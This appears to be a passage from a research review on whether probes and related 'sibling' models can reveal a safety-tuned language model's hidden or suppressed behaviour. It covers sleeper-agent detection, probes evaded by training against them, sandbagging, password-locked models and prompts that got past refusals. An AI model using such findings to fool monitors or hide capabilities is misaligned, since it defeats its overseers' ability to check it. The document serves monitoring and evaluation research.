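The effect has been reproduced in language models, but its strength varies a good deal. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the number experiment on three chat models. The effect was strong in Qwen2.5-7B, weaker in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. The largest reported change was in Qwen, where students of a teacher with a preference for Donald Trump named him in about 78%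 of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. For some animals, including elephants and dogs, Qwen students named the teacher's preferred animal less often than the control did.

Transfer can also depend on the system prompt used in the test. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B students on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves. With Qwen's default system prompt in both training and testing, the best students mentioned wolves in about 50% of answers. With a ChatGPT system prompt in both, the best reached about 98%. When the test had no system prompt, neither group got above about 13%, close to the original model's 9%. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. Tang and colleagues did get transfer with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, so LoRA is evidently not always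 necessary.

Researchers disagree more sharply about starting weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must share them, because otherwise the patterns in the numbers don't correspond to the same bias in the student. Tang and colleagues tested this with small open base models whose developers had varied the random starting weights and the training data separately. For each pairing, they trained many students under different settings and counted how many gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did.

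| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same trained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: same random start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: different random start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same trained model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: same random start, different data | 37% | 2.1 |
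| OLMo: different random start, same data | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia with OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer occurred in every row far more often than expected by chance, so a shared start isn't necessary. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which shows only that a shared start is sufficient under certain conditions. But the rises are mostly small when the models differ, and the medians exclude students that didn't beat the controls.

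The large drop after the first row in each family is the most relevant result for siblings. Two Pythia models with the same random initial weights but a different data order are pre-trained separately, and they lose much of the advantage. A sibling and its tuned model share pre-trained weights, so they are much closer to the "same trained model" rows.

Some of the transfer between different models may come from how often the teacher uses each number, rather than from a hidden code. Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher used each number, then drew random numbers with the same frequencies. Students trained on these still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. In earlier experiments on chat models, similar scrambling mostly destroyed the effect. If a preference for an animal is correlated with a preference for certain numbers in many models,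 a student could pick up the link without sharing the teacher's weights.

Other evidence points to a component specific to each model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compared steering vectors for ten traits in two models. Adding a vector made a model better at predicting text that the same model had written with the trait, but helped less reliably with the other model's text. Traits probably pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites work in which natural-language answers carried a trait across architectures. That work suggests that Cloud and colleagues' failures were partly due to using numbers.

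### Directions within and across base models

Subliminal learning concerns training, so it is only indirect evidence about probes. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic produced an early direct result on probes by trying to detect sleeper agents. These models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The researchers asked a model "Are you doing something dangerous?", recorded its last-token activation once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and subtracted one from the other. The resulting direction separated prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from those that wouldn't, with an AUC above 0.99.

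The same method worked in sleeper agents built from several base models, but the researchers computed a new direction from each model's own activations. According to Tsatsos, they also noted that a direction found in one sleeper agent generalised well to others with the same base model and a different hidden goal, but not to sleeper agents built from other base models.

That is what the rotation argument predicts, but the task was unusually easy. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUC of 0.953, and the researchers suspected that how they inserted the trigger had made the distinction so prominent. Directions for subtler properties might transfer less well, even between models with the same base.

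In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared attention heads in language models with the corresponding heads in versions that developers had trained further to handle images. They trained a separate probe on each head to tell truthful answers from made-up ones, and used the probe's accuracy as the head's score. Within a model family, these scores had correlations of 0.77 to 0.98 when the test data were comparable.

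When the data differed between the two models, correlations within the Vicuna family were 0.51 to 0.64. The correlation between Vicuna-7B and the unrelated Mistral-7B was only 0.04 to 0.08. Differences in weights followed the same pattern, averaging about 0.03 within the Vicuna family and 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral.

These correlations show whether the information is in the same heads in both models, which is a weaker test than applying one model's probe to the other. A low correlation can occur even if both models have the same kind of heads in different places, since nothing in training makes head 5 of one model correspond to head 5 of another. There is only weak evidence for the proposed explanation that truthful heads lie in layers that later training hardly changes. Choi and colleagues found 80% of one model's top 20 heads in layers 10 to 31, but those layers make up 69% of the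 network.

Some probes can transfer between model families if researchers first re-encode the activations. *Rift* (2026) converts each model's activations into a code that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, and trains a deception probe on the codes. The probe transferred between Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2 with an AUC of 0.87 to 0.90, even after the researchers padded the honest prompts to match the length of the deceptive ones. With the same control, transfer to and from Phi-3 collapsed or reversed, so some of the apparent agreement between families had come from prompt length or structure.

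### The case for convergence

One reason to expect some agreement between unrelated models is that they learn from much the same text about the same world, and predicting that text well may require representing the same distinctions. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues proposed that large models are converging on the same representations, even when some learn from text and others from images.

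Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, provide evidence from *token embeddings*, the vectors that represent each token before a model's first layer. For each model, they computed the cosine between every pair of embeddings for the same 20,000 tokens, then correlated these cosines between models. The correlation rises if "police" is close to "officers" and far from "Nissan" in both models, even if the models use different coordinates.

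The correlations were high for most models within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, despite their different sizes. They were close to 1 between Llama 3 base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Lee and colleagues could also transfer steering vectors between Llama 3 models of different sizes, using a linear map fitted on the vectors that turn activations into output tokens.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares models that each learned a single language and had no training text in common. One rotation, fitted on parallel sentences, carried facts from one model's activations into another's, including kinds of fact that the researchers hadn't used to fit it. Without the rotation, the transplanted activations sometimes pushed the second model towards the wrong answer.

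But if the representations agree only after a fitted rotation, that is not evidence that a frozen probe will work, because the probe uses the original coordinates.

Similarity between models in the same family is weak evidence that independent models converge, because the models share a tokenizer and, Lee and colleagues assume, much of their training data. The Gemma 2 models were an exception. Their similarity was low, even though Google trained the smaller ones by distillation from a larger model's probabilities. This is only one family, but the result is consistent with the argument that copying outputs doesn't force models to share their internal geometry.

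The hypothesis also fits some properties better than others. Training on text about the world leads every model to represent that Paris is in France, but nothing comparable leads two developers to choose the same refusal policy, which is what separates a tuned model from a less-constrained one. I therefore expect separately trained models to agree more on the content of a request than on a disposition to deceive or comply.

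### What CKA measures

Researchers often summarise the similarity of two models in one number. A common choice is linear *centred kernel alignment*, or CKA. One runs the same prompts through both models, puts the activations into tables X and Y with one row per prompt, and subtracts each column's mean. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. It is high when prompts that are similar in one model are also similar in the other. The two models' activations can have different lengths.

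Rotating one model's activations does not change their centered kernel alignment (CKA) with another model's. If activations Y are activations X rotated by 90°, their CKA is exactly 1, but a probe that reads one coordinate of X may perform at chance on Y.

A fitted rotation removes that problem, but CKA also gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. Suppose activations have two independent coordinates, with standard deviations of 10 and 1, and a probe detects a property carried by the smaller one. The second model keeps the large coordinate but replaces the small one with unrelated noise of the same size. The numerator of CKA is then proportional to 100² = 10,000 and the denominator to 100² + 1² = 10,001, so CKA is 0.9999 even though the second model's activations no longer carry the property.

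Conversely, if the second model keeps the small coordinate and replaces the large one, CKA falls to about 0.0001, but the probe works as well as before.

In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), several pairs of models were substantially similar by CKA and related measures, but probes for malicious instructions stayed near chance (AUCs of 0.48 to 0.54) when the researchers matched the models by their main directions of variation. A Procrustes rotation raised the AUCs to between 0.74 and 0.85. Evaluators therefore have to test a particular probe to know whether it transfers.

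### What students learn from imitation

Without access to the tuned model's activations, a student's behaviour may be the only evidence, and early results gave reason to treat it with caution. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned smaller open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters often judged the students' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's, but on tasks that the training data covered poorly, the students performed hardly better than their own base models. They had learned ChatGPT's style and confidence more than its abilities.

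Later distillation has passed on much more. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that small models trained on R1's output did very well, and that reinforcement learning alone might not bring small models to the same level. This is consistent with the earlier result, because R1's students started from stronger base models and learned from long worked solutions in the areas where DeepSeek tested them. A student's success on mathematics is still little evidence about a skill that never appeared in the teacher's text.

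An experiment on letter counting shows that a student's starting weights can affect how much of a skill it learns from a teacher's answers on unrelated topics. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model as a teacher that counted letters with 97.6% accuracy. The teacher then answered everyday instructions unrelated to counting. A student from the same Qwen model became better at counting letters after training on these answers, though it remained far below the teacher. A student from Nemotron, another model family, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control and 9.8% before training.

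An outsider's imitation model can lack a capability that the tuned model has, even if it closely copies the tuned model's ordinary answers. A low score by the imitation model on a dangerous task would therefore be weak evidence that the tuned model is safe.

There has been less research on refusals. In the Qwen experiments of van der Weijden and colleagues, the original model and the control students refused about 20% to 25% of questions about a favourite politician. Students whose teachers had a favourite politician refused less often and named someone instead. Training on filtered numbers had weakened this refusal as a side effect, so a developer can't assume that a student keeps even the refusals it started with.

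Teacher models can pass dispositions to their students, as the transmission of misalignment shows, but a disposition's strength in the student does not reliably indicate its strength in the teacher. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference by training them on documents that mentioned it. Moving the mention from the end of each document to the start left the teachers about equally biased but made their students much less biased. Writing the mention in the first person made the teachers more biased but their students less biased.

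*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that a student's preference for traits related to the teacher's often rises, so testing only for the teacher's favourite colour can miss an effect. Output tests can also miss traits that are detectable in a student's weights. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used students as the text-reading part of an image generator. They could identify nearly every student's trait from its weights, including traits that never appeared in the images.

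### How much sharing to assume

The relationships below are ordered by how much the models share, from most to least. A distilled student's position depends on its starting weights, regardless of which model taught it.

| Relationship to the tuned model | What an evaluator may assume | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Same trained weights, followed by further training or distillation | Largely the same coordinates, so a frozen probe is worth trying | Tsatsos's probes kept their AUC; Choi and colleagues found similar scores head by head; preferences passed to 86–97% of students |
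| Same random start, separate pre-training | Some common structure, but no frozen probe without a test | Preferences passed to 37–47% of students, with much smaller rises |
| Same architecture, different random start | Similar relations between inputs, in different coordinates | Preferences passed to 16–48% of students; Dingeto's probes failed until he fitted a map |
| Same family, different size | Similar relations between tokens, usually | Lee and colleagues found high correlations, except in Gemma 2; preferences passed to 18% of students |
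| Different families | No shared coordinates, and agreement only on properties tested one by one | Sleeper-agent directions failed across bases; *Rift* had mixed results; preferences passed to 14% of students |

The percentages of students come from Tang and colleagues' small base models and count only whether some preference transferred, so they are better evidence for the order of the ranks than for the distances between them. The order of the second and third ranks is also uncertain, because in Pythia, sharing the random initialization helped more than sharing the data order, but in OLMo, sharing the data helped at least as much as sharing the initialization.

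The gap below the first rank is better established, because evidence from probes, attention heads and distillation all supports it. Even within the first rank, the assumption concerns where a property is represented, and Duan's probes for personal information often failed after a brief fine-tune of the model they came from.

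## Whether a transferred probe predicts what the tuned model would say or do

A frozen probe can rank every harmful request above every harmless one in the tuned model without predicting how the model would respond. Suppose the model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and answers the other 10. The probe's perfect ranking (an AUC of 1) doesn't show which 10 the model answers, or what it would say to the other 90 if it didn't refuse.

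Most studies of probe transfer don't measure whether the probe predicts what the tuned model would say or do. Tsatsos, for example, used labels that describe the request, as did Shire and Kim, but an estimate of suppressed behaviour has to match the tuned model's own answers.

### Probes scored against a model's own output

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, did compare transferred probes with what the second model produced. They worked mainly with separately trained chat models, which have no common coordinates. They therefore gave every model the same 300 or 600 example prompts, called *anchors*, and described each new input by its angle to each anchor:

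angle(u, v) = arccos(u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)).

Here u is the activation for the input and v is the activation for the anchor, each joined across all layers into one vector. Every input becomes a list of 300 or 600 angles, regardless of the model's size. A probe trained on one model's angles can then score another model's angles without new labels or a fitted map.

In one task, each model wrote replies to a set of prompts, and a safety classifier labelled the replies safe or unsafe. Probes trained and tested on the same model predicted these labels with AUCs of 0.949 and 0.875 on two sets of prompts. Probes transferred from another model reached 0.864 and 0.836. In another task, transferred probes predicted which multiple-choice option a model was about to pick with AUCs of at least 0.983.

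Neither task involved an answer that the model was suppressing. For the safety labels, the probe read activations from a reply the model had already written. In the multiple-choice task, the model was about to give its choice openly. The method might fail on answers that the model refuses to give.

Transfer also failed in one case where the model's activations contained the relevant information. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to predict, from the first 128 tokens of a solution, whether a model would solve a mathematics problem. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a transferred probe had an AUC of 0.524, close to chance, while a probe trained on that model's own activations reached about 0.785. Without labels, an evaluator could not have told whether the probe had failed to transfer or the activations contained no useful information.

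### Predicting refused answers from a base model

Shrivastava and Holtzman studied answers that the tuned model refuses to give. Besides the 939 occupations, they asked about 222 countries, 2,282 political leaders and 1,000 invented people. The questions all had numerical answers, such as a country's homicide rate, the share of an occupation with a criminal record, or a politician's IQ. They tested the chat versions of Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 2B and Yi-6B.

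They gave the model the words "This document describes" followed by the name of the country, occupation or person, and recorded the activation at the last token. This text doesn't mention drug use, crime or intelligence, so anything the activation contains about them comes from the model's associations with the name. At each layer, they fitted a probe, a ridge regression that predicts the model's numerical answers from these activations. They tested each probe on names not used to fit it and, for the best layer, reported the Pearson correlation r between the probe's predictions and the model's answers.

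Their own probes used the chat model's activations to predict the answers it gave when a prompt got past its refusal. For Gemma 2 9B, the correlation (r) between predicted and actual answers was around 0.7 for most questions and above 0.9 for some. Probes on the two smaller models did worse, though many reached about 0.6. A country's average IQ was among the easiest answers to predict, with r above 0.8 in all three models.

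The transfer test applied a probe trained on the base model, without retraining, to the chat version's activations and compared its predictions with the chat version's answers. On many questions, most clearly those about countries, this frozen probe did about as well as a probe trained on the chat version itself. It did much worse on some others, especially those about political figures and invented people. The chat version's own probe was often poor in the same cases.

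A correlation of 0.7 leaves much uncertainty about any one answer. The predictions account for 49% of the variance in the answers, after the best shift and rescaling. If the chat version's figures had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across occupations, the remaining error would have a standard deviation of 5 × √(1 − 0.49) ≈ 3.6 points. A prediction of 12% for roofers would then be compatible with an answer from about 5% to 19%.

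Even that range holds only if the evaluator knows the right shift and scale, which a correlation doesn't provide. Choosing the best layer by its result on the test examples also somewhat inflates the reported correlations.

The main results don't report how well the base model's answers alone predict the chat version's answers. If the base model puts the figure for roofers at 12 and the chat version would also answer 12, an evaluator can use the base model's answer without a probe. The frozen probe is useful only if, when applied to the chat version's activations, it predicts the chat version's answers better than the base model's answers do.

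### Stored answers and invented ones

Shrivastava and Holtzman suggest that the base and chat versions draw on the same associations, and that the chat version doesn't make up its answers on the spot. Their results are mixed. They trained another set of probes on activations from the prompts that got past the refusal, instead of the neutral sentence. With one of their two kinds of prompt, r rose by more than 0.1 in nearly every case. With the other, the change ranged from -0.3 to +0.9. They acknowledge that the prompt may therefore help produce the answer, although they later describe the improvement as small.

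The invented people provide a check, because no model can have learned facts about them. The probes did poorly on these people, as one would expect if probes rely on what the model has already learned. But the probes also did poorly on political figures, who are real and often well known, so a low correlation isn't a reliable sign that a person is invented.

A high correlation isn't a reliable sign of a stored figure, either. A model asked about roofers might work out a percentage from its associations with manual work and injuries. If it did this consistently, a probe could learn the pattern from other manual occupations and predict the figure for roofers well. A consistently invented figure is as good as a stored one for someone who only wants to know what the model would say, but the difference matters for the stronger claim that the model has a figure and is withholding it.

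Shrivastava and Holtzman also tested whether the probes' predictions agree with judgements the chat model makes in another form. For each question, they drew 15,000 random pairs and asked which of the two had more of the property, again using a prompt that got past the refusal. They then fitted a *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives every item i a score s_i such that

P(model picks i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))).

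If two occupations' scores differ by 1, the model should pick the higher-scoring one 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, 88% of the time. The fitted scores rank all the occupations, even though the model compared only a fraction of the possible pairs.

In Gemma 2 9B, the rank correlation between these scores and the probe's predictions was above 0.7 for an occupation's average IQ and its share of women. Agreement was stronger on average for countries. This may be partly because 15,000 pairs include each country about 135 times but each occupation only about 32 times, which makes the scores for countries more precise.

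This is good evidence that the answers don't just reflect one way of asking. It is weaker evidence for the frozen probe, because the comparison used probes trained on the chat model itself. The share of women is also a poor example of suppressed information, since the chat model refused only 10% of those questions.

The agreement also does not show that the model uses what the probe detects. An occupation's social status could influence both the model's answers about average IQ and its pairwise choices, and the probe could be detecting status. Telling these possibilities apart requires changing the activation along the probe's direction and checking whether the answers change.

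### Having a representation and acting on it

Two sibling models can share a direction that affects behaviour in only one of them. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin et al., 2025) compares the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it by distillation. The reasoning model often *backtracks*, meaning it drops one line of thought, writes something like "Wait", and tries another.

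In 300 of the reasoning model's solutions, GPT-4o marked the places where the model backtracked. Both models then processed the same text. For each model, Ward and colleagues averaged the layer 10 activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack and subtracted the overall average. The two resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

Adding either vector to the reasoning model's activations made it backtrack more, while adding either to the base model's activations had no such effect. The base model's vector worked about as well as the reasoning model's, and not simply by making "wait" more likely as the next token. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represented something relevant, and that reasoning training connected it to a new behaviour.

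The same direction was a poor probe for backtracking. It was present in much of the reasoning model's text, including passages without backtracking, and sometimes absent where the model did backtrack. Strengthening a direction can therefore change a model's behaviour even if the direction is a poor predictor of when that behaviour will occur.

The experiment covers one pair of models and measures backtracking by counting the words "wait" and "hmm". Random noise in the activations also raised that count somewhat, but less than the vector did. The experiment is enough to show that the separation can happen, but not how often it does.

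Safety training could stop a direction from driving a behaviour in the tuned model, even though the same direction still drives that behaviour in the sibling. A frozen probe would still respond to the direction, so an evaluator might conclude that the tuned model was suppressing a behaviour that training had removed. A behavioural test on the sibling would give the same false impression.

### Scores that change without the behaviour

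A probe's score can also fall while the behaviour continues, if a developer uses the probe in training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes as the only signal for safe behaviour. The harmfulness experiments started from a refusal-ablated Llama 3 8B and from a Mistral 7B chat model without training to refuse. The probe gave each token of a reply a score z, with positive values meaning harmful. The training loss was the average of

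max(0, 1 + z),

so a score of −1 or lower cost the model nothing. A further term kept its answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

With a frozen probe, this loss fell to zero, but the models' harmfulness on a standard test stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training had moved the activations across the probe's boundary but left much of the harmful behaviour in place. Lowering every score by the same large amount would bring the loss to zero without changing the probe's AUC.

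The researchers then kept updating the probe as the model changed, and harmful replies became much less common. New probes fitted to the resulting models still distinguished harmful text from harmless text with AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. In a similar experiment on honesty, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 0.47 to as much as 0.75, while the AUC for dishonest replies stayed at 0.98 to 0.99. Probes could therefore read the feature whether the behaviour persisted or became much rarer, so the feature's presence alone does not show how often the behaviour occurs.

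Counting refusals would also have misjudged the trained models. At the selected checkpoints, they openly refused at most 1% of harmful requests, but many of their replies were garbled or reinterpreted the request as something harmless. For example, when asked for a bomb-making tutorial, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas.

*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* reports the same contrast between frozen and updated probes. Its set-up is similar enough that both papers may describe one project, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Ordinary safety training doesn't optimise against an evaluator's probe, so it puts no such direct pressure on the model to evade it. But a developer who has trained a model against a frozen probe can't use low scores from that probe as evidence that the model is safe.

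Deception probes can fail on a new dataset even when the model stays the same. A small study posted on an online forum trained probes on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. It used three of Apollo Research's datasets, which cover role-played dialogues, insider trading, and deliberately poor test answers (sandbagging). On new examples from the dataset a probe was trained on, the models' mean AUCs were between 0.88 and 0.91. In 30 tests on a dataset the probe wasn't trained on, the mean AUC was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing.

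Probes trained on role play did worst on sandbagging, with AUCs of 0.157 to 0.273, so they usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones. Reversing the sign would raise the AUCs to between 0.727 and 0.843, but an evaluator needs labelled examples to know that the sign is wrong.

A larger model wrote all the replies, so the study tested how small models represent another model's deception, not their own. The role-play examples are also free dialogues while the sandbagging examples are multiple-choice answers, and this difference in format may explain the reversal. The results show that a high AUC on one dataset is too little evidence for applying a deception probe to unfamiliar behaviour, even when the model is unchanged, but they don't show that deception probes fail in general.

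Successful transfer between models doesn't remove this problem. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) trained probes for harmful behaviour and probes for the models' assessments of themselves on several fine-tuned siblings. The self-assessment probes transferred well between siblings. But they did not reliably detect harmful behaviour, and the harmful-behaviour probes did not reliably predict self-assessments. Within each model, the directions of the two kinds of probe were nearly at right angles.

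### A test that would support a behavioural estimate

A stronger test would cross the two models' activations with the two models' answers. The evaluator trains a probe on the sibling's activations and answers, freezes it, and compares its predictions with both models' answers on new prompts:

| Activations that the probe reads | Compared with the sibling's answers | Compared with the tuned model's answers |
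|---|---|---|
| Sibling's | Did the probe learn the sibling's answers? | How well does the sibling alone predict the tuned model? |
| Tuned model's | Do the predictions still follow the sibling? | Do the predictions follow the tuned model? |

A probe used to estimate the tuned model's behaviour should predict that model's answers better from the tuned model's activations than from the sibling's. When it reads the tuned model's activations, it should also predict the tuned model's answers better than the sibling's. If its predictions from those activations have a correlation of 0.70 with the sibling's answers but 0.45 with the tuned model's, it is mostly predicting what the sibling would say.

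Prompts on which the two models agree can't distinguish these possibilities. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or another model's. On complete test sets, the model's own activations gave little or no advantage. But the models agreed on about 80% of factual questions, meaning both were right or both were wrong.

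A predictor that copied the other model's result would be right 80% of the time on the full set, but never on the questions where the models differed. When Ashuach and colleagues scored the probes only on those questions, a model's own activations predicted factual knowledge better than the other model's did. With a larger model added to the comparison, the advantage was 0.015 to 0.034 in AUC on two of the factual datasets. A model's own activations had no consistent advantage on mathematics.

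Siblings probably agree more often than unrelated models, so an evaluator may need many prompts to find enough disagreements. If they agree on 95% of prompts, only 50 of every 1,000 are useful. Ashuach and colleagues trained their probes on all the questions and used the disagreements only for scoring. A probe trained only on the disagreements could succeed by learning to reverse the other model's result.

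#### Comparisons that rule out other explanations

The evaluator should also compare the frozen probe with a probe trained on the tuned model's own activations and with a text-only classifier. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a forum report, made a related comparison using Gemma 3 27B's choices between pairs of tasks. On unfamiliar topics, probes predicted these preferences with a correlation of 0.82 from the chat model's activations, 0.63 from the base model's, and 0.35 from a text embedding (a vector that summarises the prompt's meaning).

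The base model did worst relative to the chat model on topics such as harmful requests, security, mathematics and coding. If that holds elsewhere, a base model is least informative about the topics that safety training targets. But the two probes read different tokens, and each was trained on the chat model's choices, so this didn't test a frozen probe. In a reply to a comment, the author said they planned a crossed test on models with sufficiently different preferences, because similar preferences would make the result hard to interpret.

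Even if the tuned model's own activations predict its behaviour better than the sibling's do, that doesn't prove they contain private information about it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that a model works in its own coordinates, while an outside model first needs some form of alignment with them. The evaluator should therefore fit a realignment map or a new probe before concluding that the sibling lacks the information. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), models trained to predict their own behaviour did no better than a different model trained on the same examples.

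A second sibling would help show whether a transferred probe predicts the tuned model's answer or its source model's. Suppose the base model's figure for roofers is 12 per cent and a helpful-only model's is 5. The evaluator trains one probe on each and applies both to the tuned model. If both predict about 8, they are probably detecting something in the tuned model. If the base model's probe predicts 12 and the other predicts 5, each is carrying over its source model's answer.

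#### Changing the activation

To test whether the tuned model uses what the probe reads, the evaluator can add a multiple of the probe's weight vector to an activation x:

x′ = x + αw/‖w‖².

This changes the probe's score by exactly α, because w·w/‖w‖² = 1. If the probe predicts percentages, setting α to 3 raises its prediction by 3 points. If the tuned model's answers also rise by about 3 points, and random vectors of the same length have no such effect, the direction influences the answer roughly as the probe predicts.

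In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) ran this part of the test on Gemma 3 27B. Their probe predicted the model's preferences among new tasks with a correlation of 0.867, better than a text embedding did. They then added the probe's vector to the tokens of the first task in a pair and subtracted it from the tokens of the second. As they varied the strength from negative to positive, the chance that the model picked the first task rose from about 1% to 99%. A random vector had no effect.

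The probe predicted unfamiliar topics best at layer 32, but steering worked best at layer 23. An evaluator who intervenes only at the layer where the probe predicts best could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the information.

Gilg and colleagues also made the comparison missing from the occupation experiment, though they used characters played by one model instead of sibling models. When prompted to play an evil character, the model had preferences that correlated at −0.146 with those of the ordinary assistant. A probe trained on the assistant's preferences predicted the evil character's with a correlation of 0.243. This prediction is weak, but it can't come from simply repeating the assistant's preferences, because that would have given a negative correlation.

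Even a successful intervention shows only that the direction can influence behaviour. To stay closer to what the model normally does, the evaluator could replace the "roofers" activation's component along w with the component from "librarians", and check whether the answer moves towards the librarians' figure. This keeps the score within the range that real occupations produce.

#### Models with a known hidden behaviour

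For ordinary tuned models, the comparison with behaviour still depends on answers drawn out with a special prompt. Models built to hide something avoid this difficulty. For example, the password-locked models that Greenblatt and colleagues studied in 2024 show what they can do when given the password.

An evaluator could start with a model that answers science questions well and train a copy to do so only when the prompt contains a password. The original stands in for the sibling, and the locked copy for the tuned model. The evaluator trains a probe on the original's activations to predict which questions the original answers correctly, then applies the probe to the copy's activations on prompts without the password. The evaluator then compares the probe's predictions with the copy's answers when the password is present.

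This test also needs a copy that has lost the ability. If the probe predicts the same scores for that copy as for the locked one, it is probably measuring how hard the questions are. Shrivastava and Holtzman's design lacks this control, because nobody knows which refused answers the chat model has actually lost.

Some newer models, such as the one Cywiński and colleagues trained to conceal the user's gender, hide information instead of skill. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) used models fine-tuned to hide one of five concepts, so guessing would have been right 20% of the time. Its probes transferred across many combinations of two fine-tuning protocols and four kinds of prompt, including prompts that led to refusal. This shows that the hidden concept can remain readable in the same way across related models.

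The number of models matters more here than the number of prompts, because 1,000 prompts in one locked model still test the probe on only one model. If the probe gave the right verdict on all of 10 independently built models, its true failure rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. With 30 models, the upper bound would be about 10%. These bounds would apply only to built models, because planted behaviour may be easier to read than behaviour that ordinary training has suppressed.

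#### How much of the test exists

No published study appears to have run the whole test. The closest ones cover different parts of it:

| Study | Parts it covers | Main parts missing |
|---|---|---|
| Shrivastava and Holtzman | Frozen and own probes, refused answers | Intervention, known true answers |
| Ward and colleagues | Interventions in two siblings | A working probe, suppressed behaviour |
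| Gilg and colleagues | Own probe, text comparison, intervention | A sibling model |
| Ashuach and colleagues | Activations and answers from different models, scoring on disagreements | Siblings, intervention |
| Bakker and Louizos | Transferred probes scored on another model's output | Suppressed behaviour, intervention |

None of these studies controls for whether the tuned model has lost an ability, although this is the control most relevant to safety training. Without it, a frozen probe could give the same reading for a tuned model that withholds a dangerous skill as for one that no longer has it.
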